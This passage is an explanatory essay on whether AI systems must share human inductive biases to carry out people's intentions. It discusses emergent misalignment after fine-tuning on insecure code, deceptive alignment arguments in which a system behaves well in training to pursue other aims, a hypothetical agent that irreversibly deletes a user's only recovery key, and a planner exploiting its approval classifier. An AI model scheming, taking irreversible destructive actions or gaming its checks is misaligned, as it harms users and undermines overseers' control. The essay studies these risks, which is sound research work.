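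Davinci's practice on ambiguous sentences and GPT-4o's training on exceptions to rules also carried over to features and scenarios that the training hadn't included.

### Whether people expected these results

Emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who found it. Betley told Quanta Magazine that it was "a totally accidental finding". But their surprise doesn't show that people in the model's place would have avoided the same result.

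Someone who read 6,000 answers in which a programmer silently gives customers dangerous code might well predict that the programmer would treat people in general with malice. The same reader would probably excuse a programmer whose customers had asked for the flaws, and the stated purpose made a difference to the models too. So the model's broad rule could resemble a human inference about character. But the model then behaves like that character, which seems less human. A person who had practised writing insecure code would be very unlikely to start giving dangerous advice, such as recommending antifreeze.

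These studies measured how far models departed from what designers wanted or observers expected, not people's inductive bias. They didn't ask people to continue from the same examples, so they didn't test either half of that comparison.

Ye and colleagues used an automated search to produce 6,575 small sets of training examples that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour beyond those examples. They then showed people the training data and asked them to predict its effect on a model. They also cite a case from outside such experiments, in which Anthropic found that business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest.

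Machine-learning researchers then looked at 64 of the datasets and tried to predict a behaviour that each one caused. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They would be expected to score 63% if they recognised the effect in about a quarter of the trials and guessed in the rest. A leading language model scored 86%. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so researchers might do considerably better on ordinary training data.

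Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Forecasting* that language models were much worse at a related task, predicting whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would clearly increase a given fault, such as flattering the user. On a test in which half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Ye and colleagues asked for a behaviour that the data did cause, while Chen and colleagues asked whether an effect would be large enough to count. Someone could see which way a dataset pushes a model without knowing how far. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly and broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour. They got better forecasts, with 69.7% correct, by combining those ratings with how common the fault was after other fine-tuning and how often the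 model already showed it. They did not test human forecasters.

The spread of bad behaviour may be easier to predict once someone has measured it in a few models. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how strongly models picked up a behaviour in the training domain with how strongly they showed it in another. For each pair of domains, results from different models fell close to the same line. But a developer needs measurements from other models to find that line and can't work it out by reading the training data.

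### Guessing what a model can do

Most users never see a model's training data and infer what else it can do from a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these inferences. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses across 79 kinds of task.

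For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's estimates didn't change. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict them fairly well. People were more likely to change their estimates after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

People sometimes drew the wrong inference from a model's correct answer. Llama-2 70B solved a problem about income and saving but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of which positions players had swapped in a football match, then got an almost identical question wrong. In each case, the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second question right. Their reasoning would have been sensible if a person had given the answers.

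Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's confidence matched each model's performance. If b is a person's estimate that an answer is right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α sets how much misplaced confidence matters. It is 1 for someone who would use the model whenever they thought it was more than 50% likely to be right, and 99 for someone who would need to be more than 99% sure. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them so that 1 is perfect. They used BERT's predictions in place of people's own estimates.

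| Model | Score when users require 50% confidence | Score when users require 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models tested when the penalty for mistakes was small and the worst when it was large. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the differences between the models' scores under the large penalty are tiny and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so GPT-4's last place could be chance.

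The low scores in that column are more informative than the ranking. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, and a score of about 0.38 means that people would have given those answers roughly a 60% chance of being right. This was true of both the weakest and the strongest model. Someone who gave every answer a 60% chance would produce much the same pattern in both columns, as long as the larger models were right more often. People's main difficulty may therefore be telling which questions a model will get wrong, whatever its size.

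## Whether optimism about human intentions depends on shared inductive biases

Anyone who gives an AI system a job relies on it to handle cases that neither its training nor the request has settled. Optimists expect systems trained by roughly current methods to handle most of these cases sensibly. According to the following argument, that expectation is justified only if the systems share people's inductive biases:

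1. Training examples and instructions leave people's intentions underspecified in some cases.
2. In those cases, a system's inductive bias decides which rule it follows.
3. People fill the same gaps with their own biases, and the result is what they would call the intended rule.
4. A system extends people's intentions sensibly only if it chooses as they would in the cases that matter.
5. So a system extends people's intentions sensibly only if its biases match theirs in the cases that matter.

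Step 1 holds for almost any real task, though the open cases may be few or unimportant. Step 2 is true nearly by definition, but it assumes that the system settles these cases alone, when it could also ask someone or leave them undecided.

Step 3 is less secure, because people may have no intention about a case they have never considered. Ilievski and colleagues point out that human intentions aren't necessarily well formed or fixed, and that the information an AI system provides can change what people want. If someone has no view yet, there is no intended rule to match, and the most a system can do is avoid choices the person would later regret.

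Whether step 5 follows from step 4 depends on what it means for biases to match. If it means only that the system and the person pick the same rule, step 5 repeats step 4. If it means that they pick the rule for the same underlying reasons, step 5 doesn't follow, because a system could reach the same choice another way, such as by predicting what the person would say. Optimism therefore depends on matching choices, and shared biases are one reason to expect them in untested cases, though there may be others.

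### Tidying a thousand files

Step 4 requires a match only "in the cases that matter", and that qualification is important. In an invented example, a woman asks an agent to "tidy my files". The agent has records of folders she cleared out herself. Every file she deleted had gone unopened for two years, and she had opened all the others more recently. Her request could mean "delete what I no longer need" or "delete what I haven't opened for two years", and the records fit both readings.

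The new folder has 1,000 files, and she would delete 300 of them. The agent follows the two-year rule and matches her choice on 950 files. Of the other 50, it keeps 49 that are useless, such as last week's boarding pass. It deletes the remaining one, a recovery key that is the only way into her encrypted backup, because she saved it four years ago and has never opened it.

A more cautious agent deletes only 200 files, all of them useless, and keeps 100 others that she would have deleted. Suppose each useless file costs her 10 cents' worth of time and losing the key costs her $5,000.

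| | Two-year agent | Cautious agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the owner | 95% | 90% |
| Chance-corrected agreement (κ) | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Useless files kept | 49 | 100 |
| Needed files deleted | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of mistakes | $5,004.90 | $10.00 |

The two-year agent looks more human-like on both measures of agreement, but its mistakes cost 500 times as much. Both measures count files without weighting mistakes by their cost.

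Random testing could easily miss the problem too. If one file in 1,000 is like the recovery key, a test on 200 random files has an 82% chance of including none. The tester would need about 3,000 files for a 95% chance of including at least one. A tester who thought of recovery keys could add one to the test, but that tester would already have noticed that the two readings differ.

Most people who saw the file's name would keep the file, because they would realise that deleting it could be disastrous and irreversible. The bias that matters here is therefore a sense of which mistakes are serious. Experiments with daxes and cue-conflict images don't measure that, because nothing bad happens to a participant who picks colour over shape.

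### Why training might find the intended rule

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, base their optimism on how networks generalize in practice. They are replying to the "counting argument" that training will probably produce a schemer, a system that behaves well in training in order to pursue some other aim later. According to this argument, there are more ways to be a schemer because a schemer could have almost any aim, while a well-behaved system needs fairly specific ones.

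Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalize at all. In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though an enormous number of rules fit those 992 answers and get most of the others wrong. They also describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training avoided such solutions and reached 98.5% on new examples.

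This is good evidence that training doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit. It is much weaker evidence about underspecified tasks, because the new addition problems were of the same kind as the old ones. The CoinRun agent would have scored similarly well on more levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training predicts performance on test sets that look fairly different. But a test set can look different without containing any case where the intended rule and an unintended one give different answers.

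Belrose and Pope conclude that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way people want, because otherwise it would have no economic value. Its value does show that the typical result is good, but developers get that result partly by adding data and discarding models that fail. A product can also sell well while getting rare cases wrong.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a system needs to have exactly the right goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies in a place where nearly every small black dot is a fly. The frog's evolution can't settle whether it is after flies or black dots. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise answer and that none is needed, because evolution and training only have to produce the right behaviour in every situation the system is likely to meet. This is a reasonable limit on step 4,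 but what counts as "likely" must depend on how often the system acts. If one file in 1,000 is like the recovery key, an agent that tidies 10,000 files will meet about ten of them.

A different reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021. He proposes that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured, and that these are largely the concepts people use. For example, a gear's angle affects the rest of a clock, but the positions of its individual atoms don't, so anything that learns to predict clocks will probably come to represent the angle.

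If the hypothesis is right, it would rule out many bizarre rules, but it wouldn't decide between two rules that both use natural concepts, such as colour and shape, "reach the coin" and "go right", or "unneeded" and "unopened". The hypothesis also seems more plausible for gears and trees than for fairness or good taste, where people disagree about what the concept covers.

Language models have a more direct source of human concepts, because they learn from human writing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) disputes the assumption that pretraining produces a neutral system for later training to shape. It cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining. This supports the optimists if those tendencies are good, but human writing also contains villains, and fine-tuning on insecure code seems to make models act like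 them. The paper also argues that what people write about AI can be self-fulfilling, so models may turn out well or badly partly because of it.

Much of this optimism also depends on current training methods. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) replies to an earlier essay by the same two optimists and argues that almost none of that essay would hold for an AI trained in a very different way. Byrnes adds that even if there were an easy technical way to keep AI controllable, it could still take control from people because of competition and failures to coordinate. If he is right, shared biases would not be enough for a good outcome, whether or not they are necessary.

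### Whether a shared preference for simplicity is enough

Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) uses an example much like the dax problem, in which a network can separate its training pictures by colour or by shape. Hubinger says training consistently finds the colour rule because it is simpler and easier to implement.

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected in the comments that the cause lies more in the data. He wrote that networks rely on texture because they train on small random crops of images, and that with more natural crops they reliably learn to use shape, as people do. A system modelled on primate vision also relied on texture, which suggests that the networks' design isn't the cause.

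Both men overstate the evidence. Ritter and colleagues found that Inception usually preferred shape to colour, and Hermann and colleagues found that their networks preferred shape much less than people do, even after training on larger crops.

Hubinger, who posts as evhub, replied that it makes little sense to ask whether data or inductive biases matter more, since the outcome depends on both. He agreed that people and networks must share biases, because both generalize well and a preference for simplicity makes that possible. But he argued that this preference alone doesn't produce a system that does what people want. Even if people and AI systems shared 99% of their biases, he wrote, the shared part would only be the preference for simplicity that every successful learner needs. The exchange ends without an answer from Turner.

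There is direct evidence that people and networks share a preference for simplicity. *From simple to complex* (2025) gave both the same classification task, built from logical rules, and both learned simple rules before mastering a more complex one. But there is also evidence that sharing this preference isn't enough, because in ConceptARC what counted as simple seemed to depend on whether a solver started from digits or from shapes. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) raises the related problem that human values are complex, so a learner that favours simple solutions may settle on a simplistic and dangerous substitute that fits the same data.

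Hubinger's claim that neural networks and people share only a preference for simplicity is harder to defend. His 99% is a figure of speech, not a measurement. Pretrained language models seem to share more specific preferences with people. When davinci could label film reviews either by sentiment or by the presence of a single common word, it nearly always used sentiment, although looking for one word is arguably the simpler rule.

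Hubinger also argues that simplicity favours the wrong goals. According to a reader's summary of his talk, he assumes that any capable system has a model of the world, a way of planning and an objective. The first two are about equally complex whether or not the system is deceptive, so the difference in complexity comes mainly from the objective. An honest system's objective has to match what its trainers want, which takes a lot of information to specify. A deceptive system can have any long-term objective, including a very simple one, because it will behave well in training anyway in order to survive.

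Robert Kirk objected in the comments that a deceptive system also has to represent what its trainers want, or it couldn't imitate a system that wants the same thing. He argued that an honest system could adopt that representation as its objective, which would add little complexity. Hubinger concedes that deception takes additional reasoning steps, so a preference for fast computation would count against it. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "easy to describe in a language that gives short names to likely outcomes", then calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely.

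The gap between the two sides' estimates shows how little anyone can derive from what is known about these biases. Hubinger estimated a chance of about 70% that language models would eventually become deceptive if developers kept scaling them up indefinitely, though he asked readers not to take the number too seriously. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The two questions aren't identical, but that can't account for most of the gap.

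The agent that deleted the recovery key wasn't scheming, so refuting the argument for scheming wouldn't solve the problem of honest systems that follow an unintended rule.

A system could also be unlike people and still be reliable enough. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, compares future AI systems with image models, which make mistakes that no person would make but can be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike their training data. An unusual rule is harmless if it goes wrong only in cases that never arise or don't matter. However, Carlsmith thinks that if systems are smarter than people and have alien drives, relying on them to turn down chances to gain power would be extremely dangerous.

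### Getting the right choice without a shared bias

More examples can help somewhat. If the woman's records had included one old file that she kept because she might need it, the two-year rule would no longer have fitted. Moving the coin in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agent. But a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that nobody could have been sure of this in advance, because the agent might have learned some odd rule that fitted the altered levels and nothing else. Extra examples rule out particular mistakes, but which of the remaining rules the learner adopts still depends on its bias.

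Explicit instructions have the same limit. The woman could write "never delete the only copy of a file". That would stop the agent from deleting the key, but also from deleting most of the files she doesn't want. And if a second copy of the key were inside the encrypted backup, the instruction would allow the agent to delete the copy outside, and nobody could then open the backup. A person would see at once that the copy inside doesn't count.

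Models often interpret instructions sensibly. The same commenter observed that language models follow instructions they have never seen before, and do so in other languages even though the instruction-tuning data was in English. This is evidence that the ability to follow instructions extends well beyond the training examples, but it doesn't show how models treat an instruction whose literal meaning conflicts with its purpose.

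Feedback after a mistake works if the mistake can be undone. An agent that moved files to a holding folder for a month before deleting them could follow the two-year rule with little danger, as long as the woman noticed within that month that the key was missing. The agent wouldn't need a human-like bias for this. But this approach wouldn't work for every task, because sent emails and payments are harder to reverse than a file move.

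Asking also helps, provided the agent can tell that the key deserves a question and the old takeaway menu doesn't.

### Predicting a choice is not acting on it

A capable model might not need to share people's inductive biases if it could predict what they would choose. Language models can probably do this in many cases. If asked whether a person would want to lose the only key to her backup, a model would almost certainly answer no. But an agent built on the same model could still delete the key, because the two-year rule doesn't require it to check that prediction before acting.

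Su and Cardie's models showed this kind of gap between knowledge and behaviour. They could identify an ambiguity when asked about it, but they answered questions without mentioning it.

Nate Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, expects this gap to widen. He thinks an advanced AI will easily predict what people wanted, but that its own goals will match their wishes under the narrow conditions of training and diverge as its circumstances and abilities change. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* also distinguishes learning human values from adopting them. Birth control is a familiar comparison, since people know that evolution favoured sex because it produces children, but that knowledge doesn't make them want as many children as possible.

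Hubinger borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra in which a child inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to keep the child happy, and some want the company for themselves. Any competent candidate can predict what the child would like to hear, so accurate predictions at the interview don't show which kind of candidate the child is hiring.

The model gives one answer when someone asks about the key, and the agent does something else when it tidies the folder. This gap can be described entirely in terms of behaviour, so it doesn't depend on hidden goals. It therefore remains even on the view of Belrose and Pope, who reject talk of what a system "really" cares about and treat a goal as only a convenient description of behaviour.

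Engineers could try to close the gap by making the agent check every action against a prediction of what its user would want. This would probably save the key, because there are only two options and the prediction is easy. This check is less safe when the system searches many options for the one with the best predicted rating. Belrose and Pope describe an imaginary hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, though they use the example to argue that such systems wouldn't scheme. With enough plans to choose from, the planner might exploit the classifier's errors by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never perform the operation. A prediction of human approval could fail in the same way, because the more plans the system searches, the more likely it is to find one that the predictor wrongly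 rates highly.

### Whether people's biases are worth copying

The argument so far treats people's choices as the standard, but people often disagree with one another, as Li and colleagues' participants did. People can still delegate work to one another without having identical biases. Employers and employees often misunderstand each other, but they can usually correct a mistake before it becomes serious, and few employees could do much damage in an afternoon. An agent that handles thousands of files in a minute has neither safeguard by default.

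People also have biases that they would disown. Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as an example of human overgeneralization. An employer who shows a system a few past hires might hold a stereotype that fits those hires as well as a fair rule does. A system that generalized from them as the employer would could score perfectly for human-likeness and still treat applicants unjustly. The owner of the files might also have deleted the recovery key herself on a busy evening, but she is unlikely to want an agent to do the same.

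In the comments on Hubinger's talk, Charlie Steiner wrote that he wants an AI that will sometimes make decisions the way he wants them made, not the way he actually makes them. Hubinger agreed, but Steiner then pointed out that there are several ways to work out what someone would want if they thought more clearly. A person's actual choices fit more than one rule, so finding their considered wishes is also an underspecified task. Something has to decide between the possible versions, and people would probably want that to be their own judgement about which of their habits are mistakes.

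Different biases can even be useful, because a system that makes the same mistakes as its user can't catch them. Ilievski and colleagues want people and machines to make up for each other's weaknesses. People would contribute common sense and the ability to learn from few examples, while statistical systems would work quickly and handle large amounts of data. They acknowledge that in many domains, teams of people and AI systems perform worse than the better of the two would alone. To address this, they propose that systems give reasons that people can assess. For example, a user who read "deleting this key because it is four years old" would see the problem immediately.

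A small research agenda aims to copy human biases selectively. *Human inductive biases*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of four people work on it full time. The entry lists AligNet, Félix Dorn's plan for a Human Inductive Bias Project, and work on exceptions by DiSorbo and colleagues. The agenda's rationale is that people learn trust, honesty and corrigibility (accepting correction from others), so researchers who understood how might be able to teach them to AI systems.

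Getting AI systems to learn honesty and corrigibility as people do is a more ambitious aim than matching human preferences for shape or texture, and the evidence for it is still thin. Neither AligNet nor the work on exceptions shows that a system can learn honesty the way a child does. People may also be a poor model for corrigibility. Children learn to accept correction, but adults often resist it, and hardly anyone would let an employer switch them off or rewrite their values. Developers may want an AI system to accept both, and human learning doesn't produce that willingness.
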